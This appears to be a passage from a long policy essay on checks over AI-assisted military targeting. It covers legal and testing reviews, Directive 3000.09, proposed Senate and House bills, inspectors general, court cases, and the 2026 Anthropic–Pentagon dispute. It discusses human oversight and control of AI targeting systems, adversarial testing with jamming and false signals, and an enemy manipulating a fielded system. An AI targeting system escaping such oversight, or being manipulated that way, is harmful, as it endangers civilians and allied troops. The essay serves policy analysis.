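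Legal advice also takes time. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical case in which a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI system, and a lawyer has 30 seconds to advise. In that time a lawyer can confirm that someone has checked the target but can hardly repeat the check.

To estimate collateral damage, analysts draw a circle around the aimpoint, sized to the weapon's effects, and look for homes, schools and other civilian buildings inside it. If they find any, they try a smaller weapon, a different fuze or another angle of attack. If civilian buildings are still at risk, they estimate casualties from the type of building and the time of day. The estimate assumes that staff have identified the target correctly and that the weapon will land where the crew aims it, so even a careful estimate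 for a barracks is of little use if the building is a clinic.

Palantir engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that their software's collateral check searches an area around a proposed target for places on chosen lists. The lists always include the global no-strike list, which can be out of date. Palantir sees potential in adding newer sources, such as phone locations and videos from aid groups, which would provide the different information that makes a second check worthwhile. But users choose the search radius, the extra data and the number of checks. If the staff who nominated the target make those choices, they decide how thoroughly their own work is checked.

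Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Pentagon policy requires a similar legal review.

The rule suits a shell or a missile, which changes little once in service, but software changes often. The Cove describes an ongoing debate among lawyers over whether a decision-support system needs another review when its model is updated, retrained or replaced, and proposes that Australia define what triggers one. Grok's arrival in Maven is the sort of change that would raise the question.

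### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued it in November 2012, and the Pentagon updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human "in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision. People often misremember it as promising to keep one there.

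The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways, so the approval process matters more than the wording of the requirement.

The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. They must all approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials must verify that the weapon can complete an attack within the time and area its operators intend, and that it will otherwise break off or request further input. They also check that testers have tried it under realistic conditions, that trained operators can switch it off, and that lawyers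 have completed their review.

Only some weapons need this senior review. A drone needs it if an operator sends it to patrol a valley for an hour and attack any missile launcher of a given model, because the operator has chosen only a class of target and the drone selects the individual one. If the operator picks a particular launcher and the drone only homes in on it, the drone is semi-autonomous and exempt. Some defensive systems are also exempt, such as a gun that intercepts missiles aimed at a ship, provided an operator supervises it and it fires only at objects, not people.

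The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. A provision listed in ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, would require the defense secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days.

Maven does not need senior review, because a person approves each strike. CSIS argues that this distinction is out of date, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that can select targets and direct other weapons against them without an operator, even if the software runs only on a server. That change would not automatically cover a system that only recommends targets, although such a system can introduce the same error at an earlier stage.

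The directive's wording may have changed. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. A revision could change the approvals, the exemptions or both.

### Testers and civilian harm specialists

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it worried that the armed services were too lenient in testing weapons they wanted to buy. The president appoints the director, subject to Senate confirmation. A major weapon cannot enter full production until the director has reported on its tests, but a bad report does not block production. Under the 2023 directive, the director also approves operational test plans for major autonomous weapons and sets standards for collecting data once they are in service.

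The office comes closer than any other part of the Pentagon to separating fielding from evaluation, because its testers have no purchase of their own to defend. The arrangement works best for large programmes, which fall under the director's oversight almost automatically, but software that a command buys quickly through a smaller contract can escape that oversight.

The Pentagon's civilian harm programme is based on an action plan that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved in 2022 to reduce civilian casualties. The plan built on work under three of his predecessors, all from Trump's first term. It placed specialists at military commands to help planners understand where civilians live and work, question assumptions about targets, and follow up reports of harm. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence develops training and doctrine.

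Civilian harm specialists ask who uses a building besides the enemy, and they may look for the answer in different places than an intelligence analyst would. A second analyst often can't add this perspective, because analysts tend to focus on whether the enemy uses the building.

### Sweden, Britain and Australia

Sweden's government appoints a delegation of lawyers and military, medical and technical experts to review weapons, and the armed forces must notify it of weapons projects. If the delegation finds that a weapon would break international law, it calls on the responsible authority to change the design, find an alternative or restrict the weapon's use. The delegation is more independent than the buyer's own lawyers, but it is still part of the executive and has no say over individual strikes.

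In Britain, serving military lawyers carry out Article 36 reviews from a doctrine centre in the Ministry of Defence. Australia's AI policy of March 2026 confirms the duty to conduct these reviews. It also requires military AI to be lawful, to follow values-based principles, and to have controls in proportion to its risks. The Cove finds that neither the policy nor other published Australian doctrine has yet explained what a commander must do when a recommendation comes from AI.

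Allies also use different phrases for the human role. One British policy document refers to "appropriate human oversight", and a related one refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, backed meaningful human control in a joint statement at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

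An article on The Cove describes the American, British and NATO phrases as closely related, since the law of distinction, proportionality and precaution underlies them all. They differ in what they imply for training, procedure and audit. None of them, on its own, specifies how long an officer must spend on a target or who must agree to strike it.

An ally's software can settle such questions by default. The author argues that Australian commanders in a coalition work in practice to whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool, even though they answer to Australian law. One proposed remedy is a "second pair of eyes" rule, which would require another officer's approval when an AI recommendation came from a partner or when expected civilian harm passed a threshold. Each unit would set the threshold, the second officer's rank and the longest acceptable delay. Both officers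 would stay in one chain of command, so some duties can be separated without giving up unity of command.

### American checks since January 2025

Several of the American checks have weakened since Trump returned to office. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want military lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders. That May he roughly halved the staff of the operational testing office. He said a review had found that the office was doing duplicate work and performing functions the law did not require, and that this slowed the delivery of weapons.

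The Pentagon also cut back the civilian harm programme. A defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the administration tried to close the Center of Excellence but needs Congress to change the law first.

Hegseth says caution had become a danger to American troops. In a speech to senior officers in September 2025, he promised to end "stupid rules of engagement". In his AI strategy of January 2026, he treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than fielding imperfect systems, and lets officials waive internal requirements that stand in the way. The White House likewise blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. But in its June memorandum it also promised rigorous testing and oversight, and systems that people can monitor and correct.

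This complaint is partly reasonable, because some reviews duplicate one another and a slow approval can leave troops with worse equipment. The memorandum is also right that somebody must remain answerable. But its section on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, not the people a strike might kill abroad.

Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had approved a revision to targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a second-hand account on a software company's website. The revision reportedly envisages systems in which AI initiates an action and a person monitors it, and warns against over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published the revision. If the account is right, for some commanders stopping a strike will mean interrupting a process already under way.

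In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC said the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, raised military objections to the 90-day rewrite of Directive 3000.09 in a letter to Hegseth, which DefenseScoop obtained and reported in *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American or allied troops, and that a host country might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy could also try to provoke such an accident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

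In his letter, Gallego warns about what might happen. The cuts alone do not show that American strikes have become less accurate, and the strike on the school in Minab may have had other causes. Secrecy makes the effect of the cuts hard to measure. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that the Pentagon often hides even basic information about its AI systems from Congress and the public. It also doubts that the Pentagon always has the data to monitor these systems itself, because many are proprietary.

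The administration is putting more of the work on autonomous weapons under a single command. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would unite the military's scattered drone efforts. Its planners intend it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). They want Congress to give it the power to buy equipment and to act in some respects like a separate armed service. If Congress does not act, they wrote, the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities.

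A command that both bought autonomous weapons and directed their use would hold two of the four roles. The practical argument for combining them is that people who fight with drones quickly learn which ones work. CSIS credits such feedback for Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield software that volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers. But the command would also have a stake in the purchase and its success, which makes an independent tester more useful at a time when the testing office has become smaller.

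Nearly all the checks in the chain depend on the defense secretary. He can replace the lawyers, reduce the number of testers and rewrite the directive, so a secretary who regards checks as obstacles can weaken several at once. A defender of the single chain could reply that this is democratic control, and that a later president can restore what this one has cut. Rebuilding would be slow, however, because experienced testers and lawyers take years to train. The checks that Congress wrote into law have been harder to remove. Hegseth could shrink the testing office but not abolish it, and the Center of Excellence keeps its legal basis unless Congress repeals it.

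## The case for oversight by legislatures, inspectors and courts

Supporters of external oversight generally accept that the armed forces should choose targets and carry out strikes, but object that one defense secretary can weaken most of the checks on how they do so. They would therefore have other branches of the state do some of the checking. A legislature can set limits by statute, an inspector general can demand the records, and a court can rule on whether a killing was lawful.

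American supporters of oversight can appeal to the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules governing them. The unbroken chain of command that Trump describes has always been subject to rules that Congress, which voters also elect, may write.

In June 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, urged Congress to use that power. Its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that if Congress does nothing, contractors, technology companies and executive officials will make the rules. ARI wanted a law covering only the decision to take a life, and argued that such a law would leave commanders the authority to fight as the mission demands.

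### Five Senate bills

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the first of five Senate bills in March 2026, and the other four followed in June. All the sponsors are Democrats and Republicans hold the majority, so the bills mattered mainly as drafts for the annual defence act.

| Sponsor | Who reviews | What the Pentagon must record | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | The defense secretary, before waiving a ban | No general scheme | Congress, within five days of a waiver |
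| Gillibrand | One very senior Pentagon official; Congress for some autonomous weapons | Logs sufficient for an investigation | Armed services committees, 15 days before first use |
| Kelly | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Target data, the system's logic, operators' actions, incidents | Defence committees, twice a year |
| Schiff | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Much the same as Kelly, plus the accountable commander | Armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees, twice a year |
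| Coons and Reed | The Pentagon | Performance and incidents after fielding | Congress, which can object to some exemptions |

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill is the simplest. It would ban autonomous weapons from killing without human authorisation and ban the use of AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). The Secretary of Defense could waive the ban on autonomous killing for a particular system for up to a year at a time. To do so, the secretary would have to certify extraordinary circumstances and an error rate no higher than that of trained people doing the same job, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. An error rate is a better test than a promise of "appropriate" judgement, but the secretary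 who grants the waiver would also certify that its conditions are met.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* leaves the approval of autonomous weapons with the panel of senior officials who already hold it under Directive 3000.09. Putting the panel into law would stop a defense secretary from abolishing it with a memo, but it would not make the panel more independent, because a secretary who wants a weapon fielded would still be its members' superior or close colleague.

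Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would bar the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that selects and engages targets without human supervision until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had certified it. The director currently cannot block a weapon. Before certification, a separate team would have to attack the system with jamming and false signals, and testers would have to repeat their work after any significant software update. Because the director answers to the defense secretary, the bill would strengthen an internal check rather than create an external one. The director's office would also have to do the extra work with its reduced staff.

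Only Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would make Congress itself a reviewer. The bill would ban autonomous weapons apart from listed exceptions, such as supervised guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles. If the Pentagon wanted a drone that could hunt missile launchers over a valley on its own, the secretary would send the armed services committees a request explaining why a weapon under closer human control could not do the job, where and for how long the drone would operate, and how it would comply with distinction and proportionality. A member would have 30 days to introduce a resolution of approval. If a committee did not act on the resolution within 20 days, it would go to the full chamber anyway. Senators could debate it for no more than 10 hours. The drone could enter service only if Congress enacted the resolution, which would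 have to name the system and its mission. The permission would lapse after three years.

That would give a body outside the Pentagon a veto over fielding, but not over individual strikes. Gillibrand's bill is weaker on software that recommends targets. It counts such software as high-consequence, so an official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman would have to approve it in writing. But the committees would only receive notice, 15 days before first use or, in extraordinary circumstances, up to 48 hours afterwards.

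The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, is also meant to speed up the military's use of AI. Its stated purposes include "maximizing autonomy" as well as review and verification by the department. A summary from Coons's office, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), argues that competition with China and Russia demands speed, and that "speed must be matched with care". The bill would require that people be able to override a system manually until it reached a reliability threshold, according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). Whoever sets that threshold and measures performance against it would have much of the power under the bill.

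### Records and reports

Kelly's and Schiff's bills both require records of how a target was selected, the system's logic and what its operators did, in enough detail for someone to review the strike later. The Pentagon would keep these records, so an outside body would still have to ask for them.

Kelly's bill would also create a collection of incident reports modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would include cases in which a system picked a target against the commander's intent and nobody fired. These near misses are valuable because records of strikes alone cannot show how often people catch the software's mistakes. Congress would receive classified briefings on the trends.

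Schiff's bill would require the fullest reports. Twice a year, three pairs of committees would receive after-action reports on significant uses of AI, including a detailed account of incidents that killed or injured civilians. They would also receive a list of fielded systems that the Pentagon could not certify as compliant. Staff could raise concerns anonymously with oversight officials, which may matter more than the reports because it would give Congress information that the secretary had not selected.

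But the bill exempts any system whose "sole purpose and outcome" is identifying potential targets. A tool such as Lavender, which only classifies people, could arguably fall outside most of the bill's requirements. Maven would be harder to exempt, because it also ranks weapons and passes on orders.

Just Security found that none of the Senate bills provides for reviews or investigations after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian harm. The after-action reports in Schiff's bill come closest, but the Pentagon would write them. The bills also do not specify how much time an operator needs for approval to be a real safeguard. Schiff's bill provides only that testers "may" examine whether operators have enough time to reject a recommendation.

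A bipartisan House bill from July deals more directly with correlated error. The bill, from Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI for the first five years, Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported. Missile defence would be exempt. The rule would help when the software has misread an image that a person can examine, but much less if the non-AI source were the same outdated database that had caused the software's error. The bill would also leave the check to the commander.

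### The 2027 defence act

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its fiscal year 2027 version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law in which Congress sets military policy (Breaking Defense, *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026). The committee was trying to regulate this area for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Its text largely followed what Coons and Reed had proposed (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Committee member Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, Cronkite News, 2026).

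Just Security summarised the four sections that bear most on targeting.

- Senate section 1647 would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility", meaning that they can supervise a system, stop it, understand the situation in which it is operating and keep its use lawful. The Pentagon would sort its autonomous weapons and military AI into two tiers of risk, review them during design and again before fielding, test them realistically, and keep a store of incident reports.
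- Senate section 1653 would have the defense secretary issue regulations that keep every use of force under an accountable human chain of command.
- House section 1502 would have the Pentagon set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.
- House section 1524 would have the Pentagon rewrite Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions on force, with rules on audits, testing and human intervention.

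None of these sections creates a reviewer outside the chain of command. Sections 1647 and 1502 require the Pentagon to examine and report on itself, while 1653 and 1524 require it to write rules for itself. They omit Gillibrand's proposed vote in Congress, the only truly external approval in the five bills. The Senate version adopts Slotkin's three bans without the waiver, which makes it stricter than her own bill. The ban on lethal autonomous weapons still depends on what counts as an appropriate level of human judgement, and in practice the Pentagon would be the first to decide that.

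Section 1524 could still matter a good deal, because the current directive does not require senior review of a system like Maven. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the section a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said that a conventional planning staff has built-in checks and balances because its members have different expertise, but that it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer.

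According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, while the Senate's had only cleared committee. The latest text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, in which the two chambers' negotiators set out a compromise, and has a section on deputy directors for the operational testing office and the availability of that office's annual reports.

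On 9 December this was still a bill, and negotiators had been cutting provisions. Zengerle (2026) reported in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* that measures to bring the two countries' militaries closer together were gone. The four sections on AI are therefore best read as what each chamber wanted in the summer, not as settled law. Even if all four survived intact, Congress would have given the Pentagon more duties without giving anyone else the job of checking that it performed them.

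### What a legislature can check

Besides passing laws, a legislature can summon witnesses, demand documents and withhold money. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Senate bills leave this weakness open, since most of them treat a person's approval as the main safeguard.

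A hearing puts a concern on the record but does not oblige the Pentagon to change anything. Its value depends on whether members ask precise questions and insist on answers. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published in Just Security in November, covers what members should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm. For a strike on a clinic, the useful questions would be narrow, such as when someone last checked the database entry and whether the approving officer saw anything besides the software's recommendation.

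These bills concern which systems the force may field, what it must record and what it must later disclose, and Congress can handle all of that in weeks or months. Critics may object that legislators are too slow and too likely to leak, and that most have never planned a strike. That would be a decisive argument against having a committee approve targets, but none of the bills proposes this.

A second worry is that the law will lag behind the technology. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but warned that it would be hard to loosen the restrictions in time as the systems improved. The drafters have partly anticipated this. Gillibrand's permissions expire after three years and the House bill's rule on non-AI sources expires after five, while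 Coons and Reed tie manual override to measured reliability. An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider a provision, but this helps only if Congress has learned something by then.

Party loyalty is a harder problem, because a majority may not want to embarrass a president of its own party, especially during a war. It didn't prevent every challenge in 2026. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interpreted both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after disputes over the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers. But if a legislature checks the Pentagon only when politics allows, someone else needs to examine the records the rest of the time.

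### Inspectors general

An inspector general is an official inside a department who audits it and investigates misconduct. Congress created most of these posts through the Inspector General Act of 1978 and added one for the Pentagon in 1982. The president appoints the Pentagon's inspector general, subject to Senate confirmation, and must by law choose on ability and integrity, without regard to party. Commanders also have inspectors general on their staffs, but these are officers who work for the commander.

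The Pentagon's inspector general can demand the department's records, subpoena documents from companies, and compel testimony from people outside the government, such as a contractor's engineers or a former official. The office can open an investigation without waiting for a complaint, and it reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense. In January 2022 it published an evaluation of how the Pentagon managed contracts for Project Maven, an AI program. It could use the same powers to compare a sample of Maven's recommendations with what analysts later found on the ground.

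But the inspector general can only recommend action, and cannot suspend a system, discipline an officer or stop a strike. The law also contains an exception that matters a great deal for targeting, because it lets the defense secretary block an investigation that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence if the secretary decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then notify Congress within 30 days, so the secretary cannot easily hide the decision.

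On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal. The dismissal emails cited changing priorities. Storch and seven others sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. She declined to reinstate them because Trump could then have given notice and dismissed them again a month later.

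Trump's defenders could reply that inspectors general belong to the executive branch, and that a president who answers to voters should be able to choose the people in it. Hegseth made a separate complaint in his September 2025 speech to senior officers, saying that complainers and poor performers had weaponized the inspector general process. A malicious complaint can stall an officer's career for months, so faster screening is a reasonable aim, but it does not justify removing the office's protection from the officials it investigates.

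The dismissals did not end the office's independence. Steven Stebbins, the acting inspector general, investigated Hegseth's use of Signal to share details of strikes in Yemen after the two senior members of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked him to. His report, published in December 2025, found that Hegseth had broken the department's rules. Hegseth declined to be interviewed and sent a written statement instead. It is encouraging that an acting official took on such a case, but Stebbins had a request from Congress and messages that a magazine had already published, and an inquiry into a classified target list would probably have neither.

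An inspector general is partly an internal check and partly an external one. The military does not appoint inspectors general, but the president can remove them, and the secretary of defense can block their access to the most relevant files. Federal judges are harder to remove because they serve for life.

### Asking a court to stop a strike

American judges have been reluctant to get involved. In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi sued to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen in Yemen whom officials had reportedly placed on a kill list. US officials regarded Anwar as a leader of al-Qaeda's branch there. His father asked the court to forbid a strike unless Anwar posed a concrete, specific and imminent threat that only lethal force could address, and to make the government disclose its criteria for putting citizens on the list.

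Judge John Bates dismissed *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* in December 2010. He held that Anwar al-Aulaqi's father had no standing to sue on behalf of an adult son who had shown no wish to use the American courts. He also held that the case raised a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. A court would have had to judge secret intelligence, the seriousness of a threat and the choice of military response. Bates found his conclusion unsettling and asked why the government needed a judge's approval to wiretap an American abroad but not to kill one. A drone strike killed the son in September 2011.

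The ruling did not settle whether judges can hear such cases. After the strike, the family sued officials for damages. In 2014 Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected the government's argument that the courts could not hear the case, but she dismissed the suit because no law gave the family a right to compensation. Congress could pass such a law. An Afghan or Iranian family would face further obstacles, since both cases relied on the constitutional rights of American citizens.

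### A court that approves targeted killings

The gap that Bates identified led to a proposal for a new court. Senators discussed the idea in February 2013 at John Brennan's confirmation hearing for CIA director. The model was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges approve wiretaps in secret. Before a strike on a named person, officials would show a judge their evidence that the person was a lawful target, and the judge would approve or refuse the strike.

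Jeh Johnson, who reviewed the legality of such strikes as the Pentagon's general counsel until the end of 2012, assessed the proposal in a speech at Fordham University in March 2013. He thought judges with life tenure would add credibility, independence and rigour. The public tends to imagine the worst about killings that officials decide on in secret, and an independent judge's approval might reassure people, but Johnson still had serious doubts about the proposal.

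One of Johnson's objections to a court that approved strikes was that it would soon lose its credibility. It would sit in secret and hear only the government's side. Johnson expected it to grant nearly every request, because officials would bring only strong cases. Critics would then call it a rubber stamp, as they already called the surveillance court. But a high approval rate could also mean that officials prepare better cases when they know a judge will read them. Congress could also appoint a lawyer with a security clearance to argue against the strike. In 2015 it adopted a version of this for the surveillance court, which can now call on outside lawyers in significant cases.

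Johnson also worried that a judge's approval might be out of date by the time of the strike, because whether a threat is imminent and whether troops could capture the person instead can change from hour to hour. To avoid this, a judge could decide in advance whether the evidence identified the right person and made that person a lawful target, and the commander could decide when to strike and whether capture was possible. A judge could also check the use of AI most effectively when reviewing identity, by asking what the software's classification was based on and whether anything else supported it.

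His constitutional doubts are harder to answer. The president might argue that Congress cannot make the commander in chief ask a judge's permission to attack an enemy in wartime. American courts also normally decide disputes between two parties, and the target would not know the case existed. Judges do issue search warrants after hearing only the police, but a warrant usually leads to a case that the suspect can contest, which a person killed in a strike cannot do. In testimony to Congress in 2013, the law professor Stephen Vladeck proposed avoiding both problems by having courts hear damages claims after a strike, when there would be opposing parties and no military operation to delay.

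The number of targets is a bigger obstacle to the proposal than any of these objections. It was designed for a few named people whom officials had studied for months. No court could examine every target at the pace of the Iran campaign, and most of those targets were presumably not individual people. A court could instead review the software's criteria for placing people on a target list, its tested error rate and the checks that follow. The surveillance court does something similar under a 2008 law, examining the government's rules for some foreign surveillance each year without approving every target. Such a review would probably miss a single clinic that the database lists as a barracks, but it might find that nobody has to check how old the entries are.

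### Investigation after the strike

In December 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled in a case that the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel had brought against the government over targeted killings. The court rejected the government's argument that judges should not review such killings, but it declined to ban or approve the practice as a whole. Aharon Barak, the court's recently retired president, wrote that the legality of each killing depended on the facts.

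The court set conditions for attacking a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities. The army must have well-founded and thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activities. It must not kill the person if it can use less harmful means, such as arrest. The expected harm to other civilians must be proportionate. After the attack, a thorough and independent investigation must examine the circumstances of the strike and how precisely the army identified its target. The court kept the power to review the investigators' findings.

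Barak accepted that commanders have the military expertise, and the court would ask only whether a reasonable commander could have made the decision. This answers the complaint that judges would be choosing targets. Most of the review would also come after the strike, too late to delay it.

The ruling cannot by itself ensure that the investigation is prompt. In July 2002 Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on a house in Gaza to kill Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, and also killed more than a dozen civilians. The government set up a commission to examine the strike only in 2008, after further litigation. In 2011, nearly nine years after the strike, the commission reported that faulty intelligence had led to disproportionate harm and that nobody had committed a crime. Such a long delay makes a finding about faulty intelligence less useful to the people planning later strikes.

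The European Court of Human Rights has gone further in defining what counts as a proper investigation. *Hanan v. Germany*, decided in February 2021, arose from a strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in September 2009. Taliban fighters had seized two fuel tankers, which became stuck on a sandbank, and a German colonel feared they would use them to attack his base. An informant repeatedly assured his staff by telephone that only insurgents were present, but repeated assurances from the same person were not an independent check. The colonel ordered American aircraft to bomb the site, and the bombs killed many civilians, including two young sons of Abdul Hanan.

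Hanan argued that Germany had failed to investigate his sons' deaths effectively. He did not ask the court to rule on the strike itself. Under the court's test, investigators must be independent of the people involved, both formally and in practice. They must act promptly, and their inquiry must be able to establish whether the force was justified and identify those responsible. The public must be able to scrutinise the process, and the victims' family must be able to take part as far as necessary to protect their interests. The court allows for the difficulty of collecting evidence in a war zone.

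The judges unanimously found no violation by Germany. Federal prosecutors, who were outside the colonel's chain of command, had examined what he knew when he gave the order. They closed the case in 2010 because he had believed that no civilians were there. The judges also noted that a German parliamentary inquiry had exposed the strike to a high level of public scrutiny.

Officers may fear that outside investigators will judge them with hindsight and make them too cautious to act. *Hanan* should reassure them, since the prosecutors looked at what the colonel believed at the time and brought no charges. Victims' families have more reason to be dissatisfied, because an investigation can meet every part of the test and still end with nobody liable.

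A criminal investigation is a poor way to discover why a system mislabelled a building, because prosecutors can stop once they have established what the commander believed. An inspector general or a parliamentary inquiry can go on to ask who tested the software and why nobody updated the map. Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind only members of the Council of Europe, which include Germany and Britain but not the United States or Israel.

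## The case for checks from outside government

Congress, inspectors general and the courts all belong to the state fighting the war. Some critics think a state at war will not reliably check itself. Legislators don't want to seem disloyal to troops in combat, judges hesitate to overrule commanders, and officials can classify the evidence. The people a strike kills are usually foreigners, who can't vote the government out.

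The record partly supports this view. Israel took nearly nine years to report on the Shehadeh bombing, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general without the notice the law required. But Israel's Supreme Court set conditions for targeted killings during a conflict, and German prosecutors examined the Kunduz strike while German troops were still in Afghanistan. The better argument for outside checks is that outsiders can keep asking questions when a government stops cooperating.

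The company that supplies the AI could serve as an outside check. It knows its software better than anyone else, but it earns money from the military that uses it. Foreign governments and human rights groups do not have this conflict of interest, but they know much less about the software.

### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 a supplier insisted on limits to how the Pentagon could use its product, and the Pentagon blacklisted the supplier. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of the resulting lawsuits in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

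US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 its terms allowed uses including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

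That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Chief executive Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The dispute was mainly about who sets the limits, since the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

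A military operation then worsened the dispute. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Press reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the contractor's use of Claude.

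### The break in February 2026

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security.

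Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following day. According to Human Rights Watch, US forces reportedly relied on Maven, with Claude built in, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions.

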